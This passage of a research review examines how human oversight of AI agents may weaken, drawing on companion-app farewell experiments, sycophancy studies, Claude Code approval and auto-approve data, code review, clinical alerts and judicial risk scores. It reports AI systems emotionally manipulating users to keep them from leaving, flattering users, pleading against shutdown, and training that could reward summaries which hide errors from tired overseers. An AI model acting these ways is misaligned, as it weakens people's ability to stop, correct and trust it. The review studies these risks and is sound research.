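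Some evidence suggests that people would underestimate their own susceptibility to persuasion by AI. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. The study measured changes in moral judgment, not intervention. Still, it suggests that asking overseers how much they trust an AI system may be a poor way to track its influence on them.

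### Appeals when a user says goodbye

Users interrupt an AI system in a small way when they end a conversation with a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six such apps respond when users leave. The researchers had a language model play users who chatted briefly with each app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. They classed 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They found none in the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. The most common type was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon, which some users might take as ordinary politeness.

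To test the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye to it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six replies. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 s | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 s | 0.9 |
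| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 s | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 s | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 s | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 s | 3.6 |

The reply closest to Nao's plea had the smallest effect of the five, and the hint had the largest. The hint worked by making people curious, and the more aggressive replies worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to complain. Guilt explained none of the effect. In a sample of conversations where people replied to a manipulative message, 75% restated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

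In a further experiment, 1,137 people reported how they would react to such messages. Begging made them more inclined to stop using the app, but the hint, which had kept people longest, did not.

These experiments measured continued chatting, not oversight. Participants didn't have to judge whether the chatbot was doing harm, and staying a minute longer had almost no consequences for them. A similar delay could matter with an AI agent. If an agent were deleting one file per second, and a message beginning "Before you stop me" delayed its overseer by an extra 82 seconds (the difference between the hint and the neutral goodbye), the agent would delete 82 more files. It is unknown whether people would wait in such a situation.

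### Flattery and dependence over time

Sycophancy is harder to notice than a plea because it doesn't happen at one identifiable moment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the tested Reddit posts where forum members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

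They then tested the effect on people in two experiments. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A hidden instruction made the chatbot treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the flattering version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted its competence 8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

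The comparison exaggerates what removing the flattery from an ordinary chatbot would do, because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap in trust may exist because people disliked the critical chatbot. The experiment does show that people prefer the version that makes them less self-critical. They were also about equally likely to describe either chatbot as objective or fair, so asking overseers whether an AI flatters them is unlikely to reveal much.

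Cheng and colleagues measured trust, preference and intentions, but did not give participants an AI error to stop. Flattery could plausibly weaken oversight, but this is untested. In a simple, direct test, a coding agent could praise some developers' plans and respond neutrally to others', then present everyone with the same planted error and the same harmless actions. This would test whether praise makes developers require stronger evidence before intervening.

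Attachment takes time to form, so single conversations also provide little evidence about it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation over several weeks. People who used the chatbot more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial measured well-being and reliance but didn't test whether people would stop or override the chatbot.

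Evidence that attachment can turn into resistance comes mainly from users' reactions when companies changed their products. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the companion app Replika reported something like grief when the app removed erotic roleplay. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested against its withdrawal. These users were customers rather than overseers, but a manager deciding whether to shut down a popular system would have to take people like them into account.

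Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment patterns", where users' beliefs, values or actions drift away from reality, for example when a chatbot confirms a false suspicion about a partner. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to rate such conversations favorably. The study measured the content of the transcripts and users' ratings, not intervention, and a transcript usually can't show what the person did afterward. Its findings are more relevant to what happens when developers use ratings like these to train the next model.

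### Training on approvals

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop between flattery and fatigue. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. An alert overseer may examine an agent's plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may approve the same plan because the explanation reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success, training may favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is a poor measure of what the developer wants, which is correct and well-checked work.

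The earlier worked example shows how large the incentive could be. Its two overseers supervise an agent that gets 10% of its actions wrong. The overseer who reads every request approves 90.2% of the actions, while the one who reads only 36% of requests approves 96.4%. If a new style of summary made the first overseer read as rarely as the second, training on approvals would favor that style, even though missed errors would rise from 20 to 71 per 1,000 actions. To get 96.4% approval from an overseer who reads every request, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 2%. The approval rate alone does not show whether the agent made fewer errors or its overseer read fewer requests, and changing the summaries may well be easier than reducing errors.

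Approvals from inattentive overseers are also weaker evidence of good work. The gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong actions is H − F, which is 78 points for the careful reader and about 28 for the inattentive one. Training on the inattentive reader's approvals would therefore reward correctness much less.

Research supports some parts of the argument. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found sycophancy in leading AI assistants and traced it partly to human judges who preferred answers that matched users' beliefs. In the ratings collected by Cheng and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, people also gave good marks to responses that did not serve them well. However, these findings concern what people like in a conversation, and a person can like an answer after reading it closely. They don't show what happens when tired people approve an agent's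 actions.

Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility but report no test of it. They do not show that any developer trains agents on answers to permission prompts, that approvals from tired overseers change an agent's style, or that the new style makes later overseers less careful. Complaints would also weaken the loop. People will probably complain if an agent deletes the wrong folder, even if someone approved the deletion, so the argument is strongest for errors that stay hidden. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from AI models. Mitchell and colleagues worry that this weakens human correction further, but it would also put fewer approvals from tired overseers into the training data.

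Researchers could test whether approvals from tired reviewers teach an agent to write explanations that hide errors better. They would train one copy of the agent on approvals from the start of reviewers' sessions and another on approvals given after a hundred prompts. Fresh reviewers would then judge the same planted errors, with each copy writing its own explanations for them. If the reviewers missed more errors with the second copy's explanations, that would show the effect.

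Mitchell and colleagues propose a check that takes less work, which is to track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. A correlation would be hard to interpret, because tired users may ask for shorter summaries. The researchers also argue that developers should train on approvals only after auditing them against independent measures of oversight quality. For instance, a developer might discard approvals given in less than a second.

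### Reluctance on moral grounds

An overseer may also leave a system running because they believe shutting it down would wrong it. Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Such answers do not prove manipulation, because some people believe, after careful thought, that an AI system could have experiences or interests that matter morally. If they are right, their reluctance is not a mistake. In the formula for β*, harm to the system is part of K, the loss from a needless stop, so it justifies a higher criterion just as lost work does.

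One reason to give this view some weight is that there is no agreed test for whether an AI system has experiences. People have also often been slow to recognize the interests of beings unlike themselves, and a mistaken permanent deletion can't be undone. An unsure overseer might reasonably hesitate to erase a system over a minor fault.

On the other side, the cues that move people are poor evidence that a machine feels anything. The researchers scripted Nao's fear of the dark, and a person in another room was controlling the robot. Students said a robot arm looked as if it was dying when its motors had only lost power. A language model trained on human writing can produce a moving plea whether or not it has any experiences. And if a system is endangering people, harm to them counts too, as part of L. Many shutdowns are reversible, so concern for the system is often a reason to save its memory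 before shutting it down rather than to keep it running. Someone who takes AI interests seriously could accept all of this and still object that a company whose product is at stake is not a neutral judge of how much those interests count.

Landes and colleagues distinguish between people who change their minds because an AI's reasons convince them, who may grow morally, and people who simply defer to the AI, who may lose understanding. Two signs that a judgment about shutdown is considered are that the person held it before the system said anything, and that it depends on relevant facts, such as whether the system's memory will survive, rather than on how pleasant the system's voice is. Neither sign is conclusive, since people also change their minds for good reasons while working with a system.

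Existing questionnaires measure only people's beliefs about AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), for example, asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Someone could agree strongly and still shut down a dangerous system without hesitation.

Organizations could ask overseers in advance what they would refuse to do and why. If someone has always said they would not permanently erase a system, refusing to do so later does not mean they have become less willing to intervene. An organization that knows about the objection can give that task to someone else and keep the person in a role where they only have to pause the system.

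## Records of deployed systems

The experiments described so far lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks, and participants usually knew they were being studied. Companies, hospitals and governments keep logs, sometimes for years, of people doing their actual jobs with automated systems, but these logs rarely show which approvals were mistakes.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how supervision of a coding agent changes with experience, among people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

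Taken alone, this looks like erosion. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

Anthropic attributes this to people changing how they supervise as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, because they can object at the next prompt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes off course. This style suits software development because developers can test code and compare versions before releasing anything.

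The interruption figures are weaker support for this than they look, because people interrupt for many reasons besides catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and in 14% the users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The published curves also don't show whether the people who turn on auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Suppose experienced users never interrupted their auto-approved sessions, which contained 40% of their turns, and interrupted 15% of the turns in their other sessions. Their overall rate would still be 9%, even though none of them interrupted the agent when it had the most freedom.

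Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate. A user who stops the agent at 1% of its actions will interrupt about 5% of turns with five actions and about 9% of turns with nine. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a message from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. Expertise there meant knowledge of the task, not time spent with the agent. But if long-standing users also assign larger tasks, they could interrupt more turns without being more watchful.

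A permission prompt comes before an action, but even a watchful user may interrupt only after it. The delay matters little when the agent edits a file the developer can restore, but a great deal when it deletes the only copy of a database. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions an agent takes would still be irreversible.

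The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The interruption data don't include how many of those turns went wrong, so we can't tell from them whether users interrupt too rarely.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

People who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Anthropic published its figures in February 2026, so anyone who signed up after September 19 and had already reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Lighter users had not yet reached that number, and some had presumably stopped using the agent.

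This alone could produce much of the rise in auto-approval. Let s be the share of newcomers who reach the later stage, a their auto-approval rate at the start, and a′ their rate later on. Let b be the starting rate of everyone else. Comparing late sessions with all early sessions gives:

change = (a′ − a) + (1 − s)(a − b)

Only the first term is a change in anyone's behavior. Suppose a fifth of newcomers reach the later stage, and they auto-approve 36% of their early sessions while the others auto-approve 16%, for an average of 20%. If the first group later auto-approves 40%, the curve rises by 20 points, 16 because the others are absent and 4 because people changed their behavior. The real split is unknown, but Anthropic could calculate it from how often the people who reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50.

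Newcomers also started with the prompts on by default. Someone who always wanted to work without them would look like a careful overseer until they found the setting to turn them off, and a relaxed one afterwards. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and also that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Growth in users can hide a trend as well as create one. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests it fell because the newer users were more varied and because people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

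The drop in interventions among Anthropic's own staff looks more like a reasonable response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled. However, Claude judged which tasks were most challenging and which had succeeded, and the success figure covers only the most challenging ones.

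An agent can also reduce interruptions by asking more questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. If a new version asked when users would otherwise step in, interventions would fall even though the overseer, and perhaps the agent's error rate, had not changed.

### Prompts that no longer appear

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in March, so the rejection rate apparently fell from 7% to 3%, though the two figures may not cover comparable users and prompts.

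By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

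An override rate counts only the prompts that users see, so it can leave out the least careful users. Suppose four developers each see 100 prompts. Three reject 3 each, and the fourth, who never reads them, rejects none, so the override rate is 2.25%. If the fourth developer turns the prompts off, the rate rises to 3%, even though a quarter of the actions now go ahead with no chance of review.

An approval rate of 97% also does not prove that users were inattentive. By the override-rate formula, it proves that they missed errors only if more than 3% of the requested actions were wrong. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, also uses a classifier to review actions. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, close to the 3% that people reject in Claude Code. Yet in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than Anthropic's classifier did. Reviewers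 with similar override rates can therefore provide very different levels of protection.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. This is plausible, because plans are easier to judge than shell commands and appear less often. But people may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Given this split, users would probably reject a larger share of plans than of commands even if they read every prompt. The 39% rejection rate does make it unlikely that users have become generally reluctant to say no to the agent.

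### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

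These percentages are of flagged sessions only. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands attract attention, 2.4% of those would be. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe. Ruling this out would require the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode.

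Users also choose which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, the sessions with the most potential for serious harm end up in the manual group. Even a fair comparison of the two modes would not show whether manual reviewers had become less careful over time.

On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, which makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The remaining prompts therefore come disproportionately from sessions where something has already gone wrong, so a higher rejection rate won't mean that users have become more vigilant.

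The type of work also changed. Anthropic found that across about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the share devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. Developers see different commands when deploying a program than when looking for a bug, so this shift alone could have changed the override rate.

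### Reviews of AI-written code

Following the same people over time avoids the problem of users joining and leaving. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) follows 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 code changes by AI agents in public software projects on GitHub. The 11,429 reviews cover 207 days between January and July 2025. The paper has the same number of reviewers as *Habituation at the Gate* and almost identical approval rates, so the two papers probably analyze the same records and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

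The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.6% in the second. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change. Among the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last.

In the same projects over the same months, approval of human-written code showed no consistent rise or fall, so reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general. The size of the code changes did not explain the rise in approval of AI-written code either. When Yu and colleagues analyzed the date and the reviewer's experience together, approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date.

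This last result counts somewhat against new AI models as the explanation for the rise, because a better model would reach all reviewers at around the same time. But every reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the analysis can only partly separate the effects of experience and date. Agents' code can also improve as a team gains experience, if its members learn to write clearer instructions or to give the agent tasks it handles well, and it would be reasonable for reviewers to approve more of that code.

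Yu and colleagues had no data on defects found after a change was accepted, which they say would be the cleanest test of whether the code improved. If every review without an approval counts as an intervention, the share of faulty changes would have to have fallen by at least 15 percentage points for better code to fully explain the rise among the 173 frequent reviewers. That is a large improvement for seven months, though not impossible for coding agents.

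The wording of comments might have shown whether reviewers were reading less carefully. Yu and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often reviewers referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something to be done. None of these measures declined reliably. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of the records and 17.5 in the last. *Habituation at the Gate* reported that reviewers wrote fewer comments, which is compatible with these results if they commented less often but just as specifically. However, half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, so a decline would be hard to detect.

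The researchers then turned the comments into text embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They trained a classifier to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's comments. Its F1 score, which combines the share of late samples it found with the share of its "late" answers that were correct, was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always answering "late". Its advantage in accuracy was larger, at 66% compared with 55%, but it labeled about six in ten early samples "late", so it would be a poor way to monitor any individual reviewer.

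A change in a reviewer's comments is also not necessarily a sign of habituation. A reviewer who moves from a project's login page to its payment system will write different comments while reading just as carefully. Approval rates tended to change before the technical specificity of comments did, so the wording of comments is unlikely to provide an early warning.

### Alerts that clinicians override

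In medical research, to "override" an alert means to proceed despite a machine's warning, which is almost the opposite of stopping the machine from acting. For example, a doctor overrides an alert by prescribing two drugs after the prescribing system warns that they interact. A high override rate in a hospital therefore resembles a high approval rate for permission prompts, because in both cases people go ahead after being prompted to reconsider. Earlier studies found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, often for good reasons.

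*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, such as reminders to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

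Each additional reminder a clinician received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (14% instead of 20%, for example). When the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was five percentage points higher, acceptance was 10% lower. The number of patients a clinician saw had no clear association with acceptance. These findings are consistent with the idea that too many uninformative alerts make people less responsive, but they come from comparing clinicians with one another, not from tracking each one over time.

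Ancker and colleagues examined newly introduced reminders for change over time. If people become desensitized to an alert, acceptance should peak early and then fall. Only one of six reminders, for flu vaccination, followed this pattern, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

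This is only weak evidence against habituation. The analysis covered six reminders and 46 clinicians, whose organization had used the same records system since 2003. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had already learned to dismiss reminders in general, acceptance of a new one would start low and have little room to fall. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But doctors may have dealt with the most suitable patients first, which could also explain the decline.

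When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. This could be habit or a consistent response to a patient who doesn't want a vaccine.

The medical records also show how a change in staff can shift an average. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and physicians 0.2%. The share of nurse practitioners among the clinicians rose from 11% in 2010 to 17% in 2013. If both groups had kept to those rates, the change in staff alone would have raised average acceptance from 0.28% to 0.32%, an increase of about 15%.

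Override rates also depend on the alerts themselves. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Most of the reminders in the New York study also appeared when clinicians opened a chart.

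Some staff go further and switch alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, found cases where staff had disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had left them exhausted. The alarms these staff would have ignored then no longer appear in the records, as also happens when developers bypass permission prompts.

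### Judges and employment counselors

In Kentucky, judges' decisions moved away from the algorithm's advice. In 2011, the state made a risk assessment mandatory in decisions about releasing defendants before trial. Release without monetary bail became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, but judges could overrule it. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Instead it rose from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time, though some of those defendants were still released after paying bail.

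Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the initial changes in bail decisions faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Judges overrode the risk score more often over time, which is the opposite of what people fear from automation. Oversight did not necessarily improve, since the judges may have been restoring the practices that the law was meant to change rather than correcting the score's mistakes.

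Judges' incentives could explain some of the pattern. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge may face public blame, but few people notice when a defendant is held needlessly. In the formula for β*, the judge's own losses from approving a mistaken recommendation to release are large compared with those from overruling a correct one, so the judge needs little evidence to overrule.

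A court's average override rate also depends on who its judges are. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. With differences this large, a few retirements or a new way of assigning cases could noticeably change the court's rate.

Poland's employment counselors rarely overruled the algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counselors changed the assigned category in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counselors had done so at least once. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counselor. If each counselor had assessed that many, 0.58% would be an average of little more than one change per counselor.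 The share of overseers who have ever intervened can therefore be high even when interventions are rare.

Overruling the algorithm took effort and carried some risk. Counselors had to type a justification, which the ministry could check, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. They were also short of time. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

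Yet the counselors had considerable influence that did not appear in the override records. They decided how to phrase the questions and which preset answers to select. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so a counselor might select "health restrictions" or "too much competition" instead. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counselors working around the system without openly correcting it. A counselor who expected the algorithm to assign the wrong category could enter answers that produced a different one, and the log would show agreement with the algorithm.

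Counselors also varied in how they treated the result. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to what the unemployed person wanted. The override rate of 0.58% does not show these differences. It also covers too short a period to show erosion, since the counselors may have been just as reluctant to overrule the algorithm in their first week.

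### Directions of change and rival explanations

The records count different things, so the table gives the direction of each change and possible explanations other than a loss of willingness to intervene.

| Record | Change | Period | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions on full auto-approve | Up from about 20% to over 40% with experience | September 2025 to early 2026 | Better AI, lighter users dropping out, prompts on by default for newcomers |
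| Claude Code turns that users interrupt | Up from about 5% to 9% with experience | Same | Harder tasks, longer turns, lighter users dropping out |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic staff | Down from 5.4 to 3.3 | August to December 2025 | Better AI, different tasks, an agent that asks more questions |
| Claude Code permission prompts rejected | Down from 7% to 3% | March to August 2026 | Better AI, users moving to other modes, rules that remove some prompts |
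| Approval of AI-written code | Up from 30.5% to 36.6% | January to July 2025 | Better AI, better instructions, easier tasks |
| Acceptance of new clinical reminders | No consistent change | 2010 to 2013 | Habituation before the study began, seasonal changes in patients |
| Kentucky judges' use of the release default | Down after an initial rise | After 2011 | Different defendants, different judges, experience of the score's mistakes |
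| Polish counselors' changes to categories | Rare, with no trend reported | From 2014 | Workload, required justifications, changes made through data entry |

Three of these records are especially easy to misread. Neither the rise in interruptions nor the judges' return to old habits shows that people caught more errors, although the first looks like greater vigilance and the second like independence from the machine. The fall in interventions at Anthropic has the strongest evidence that the AI improved, although it looks like erosion.

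### What records alone can establish

Records are most reliable for determining whether people had a chance to intervene. If a quarter of sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, nobody can reject a prompt in those sessions unless the user turns the prompts back on, however good the agent is and whatever the user's reasons were. This lost opportunity doesn't necessarily mean that users are less willing to intervene, but an organization that relies on the prompts as a safeguard needs to know about it.

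Sufficiently detailed records can also rule out some rival explanations. Analysts can follow the same people over time to account for dropouts, compare the same kinds of action to account for changes in the work, and use only periods when the interface stayed the same. The code review data come closest to this. They also include human-written code as a comparison group, which the published figures on permission prompts all lack.

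If an interface change reaches people at different times, researchers can use the delay to estimate its effect on supervision. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans before it did on enterprise plans. Comparing the two groups before and after August 14 could show how much the new default changed supervision, if the groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. This comparison resembles the stepped design that Wang and Baiocchi propose, but without random assignment.

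A better AI is the hardest explanation for rising approvals to rule out, because doing so requires knowing which actions were wrong. Linking approvals to later events, such as developers undoing a code change or restoring a deleted file, would help. If approvals rose and developers later undid a smaller share of the approved changes, the code had probably improved. But a team that had become less careful at every stage would leave similar records, because its developers would notice fewer faults to undo.

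Some records are wrong about whether anyone was supervising. Anthropic had Claude estimate how often a person was involved in the actions of other companies' agents, and it estimated 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Staff checked a sample and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats these percentages as upper limits.

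## Self-reports and incident reports

Logs of approvals and interruptions rarely include the reasons for them. An organization can ask its overseers why they approved or interrupted, how much they trust an AI system, how carefully they check it, and whether their trust or checking has changed. Their answers can reveal things no log contains, such as a manager who discourages overrides. The answers are much less reliable as a measure of how closely overseers check or how much the AI has influenced them.

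### What the questionnaires ask

Trust questionnaires cover what people think of a system, while reliance questionnaires cover what they do with its output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on another party's advice. Complacency questionnaires mostly cover general attitudes, such as whether constantly monitoring a machine is a waste of time.

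In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published one of the best-known trust scales, based on studies of the words people associate with trust and distrust. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some are negative, such as that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it, and others are positive, such as that it is reliable.

A higher score on such a scale is as ambiguous as a lower override rate. If a coding agent's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, a developer should agree more strongly that it is reliable. Wariness is closer to willingness to intervene, but a wary developer with a deadline may still approve everything.

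### How well the answers predict behavior

Attitudes toward an AI can change while behavior stays the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favorably when it carried an AI label, but the label did not affect their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. People also sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*.

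People's confidence in their own skill may be a better predictor. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who felt more capable were less willing to defer, so experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. But an overseer who defers less is not necessarily better. In the same literature, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Such confidence could raise the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

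Asking people about a decision they have just made seems more informative than asking them about AI in general. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with an AI's advice 50% of the time when they said they had used the available evidence and 64% when they said they had not, so their reports were related to what they did. However, some participants may have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the advice, and agreeing less is an improvement only if the advice was wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers' ratings of their checking were also more useful than their ratings of their confidence.

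Even a questionnaire with some predictive power may be of little use for judging individuals. For example, trust scores and missed errors might have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow bell curves, a person in the more trusting half of a team would have about a 60% chance of being in the half that misses more errors, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

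### Surveys of professionals

Most recent surveys cover people who use AI at work, only some of whom have a formal duty to supervise it. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about AI in their jobs. Of these, 65% described its role as helping them do the work and 35% as doing the work for them. The Decoder pointed out that an earlier analysis of Claude conversations had found a nearly even split. People may overestimate their own part in the work. The difference could also arise because the conversations came from a different group of users, and because someone who delegates a lot contributes many conversations to the usage data but only one answer to a survey.

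Surveys that ask directly about change have another weakness because respondents must remember how they used to behave and judge both periods by the same standard. A third of the developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions said they had become less careful. Developers whose idea of careful reading slipped along with their actual reading of prompts may have reported no change. Others may have reported a decline that was reasonable because the agent had improved. The figure is good evidence that many developers notice a change in themselves, but the true share could be higher or lower.

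Professionals may also be especially reluctant to admit outside influence. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The listed prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

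### Experts who took the agent's side

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial of the same problem with an AI agent. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code and recommend whether the cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory program for farmers.

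Before making a final recommendation, participants made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, but participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

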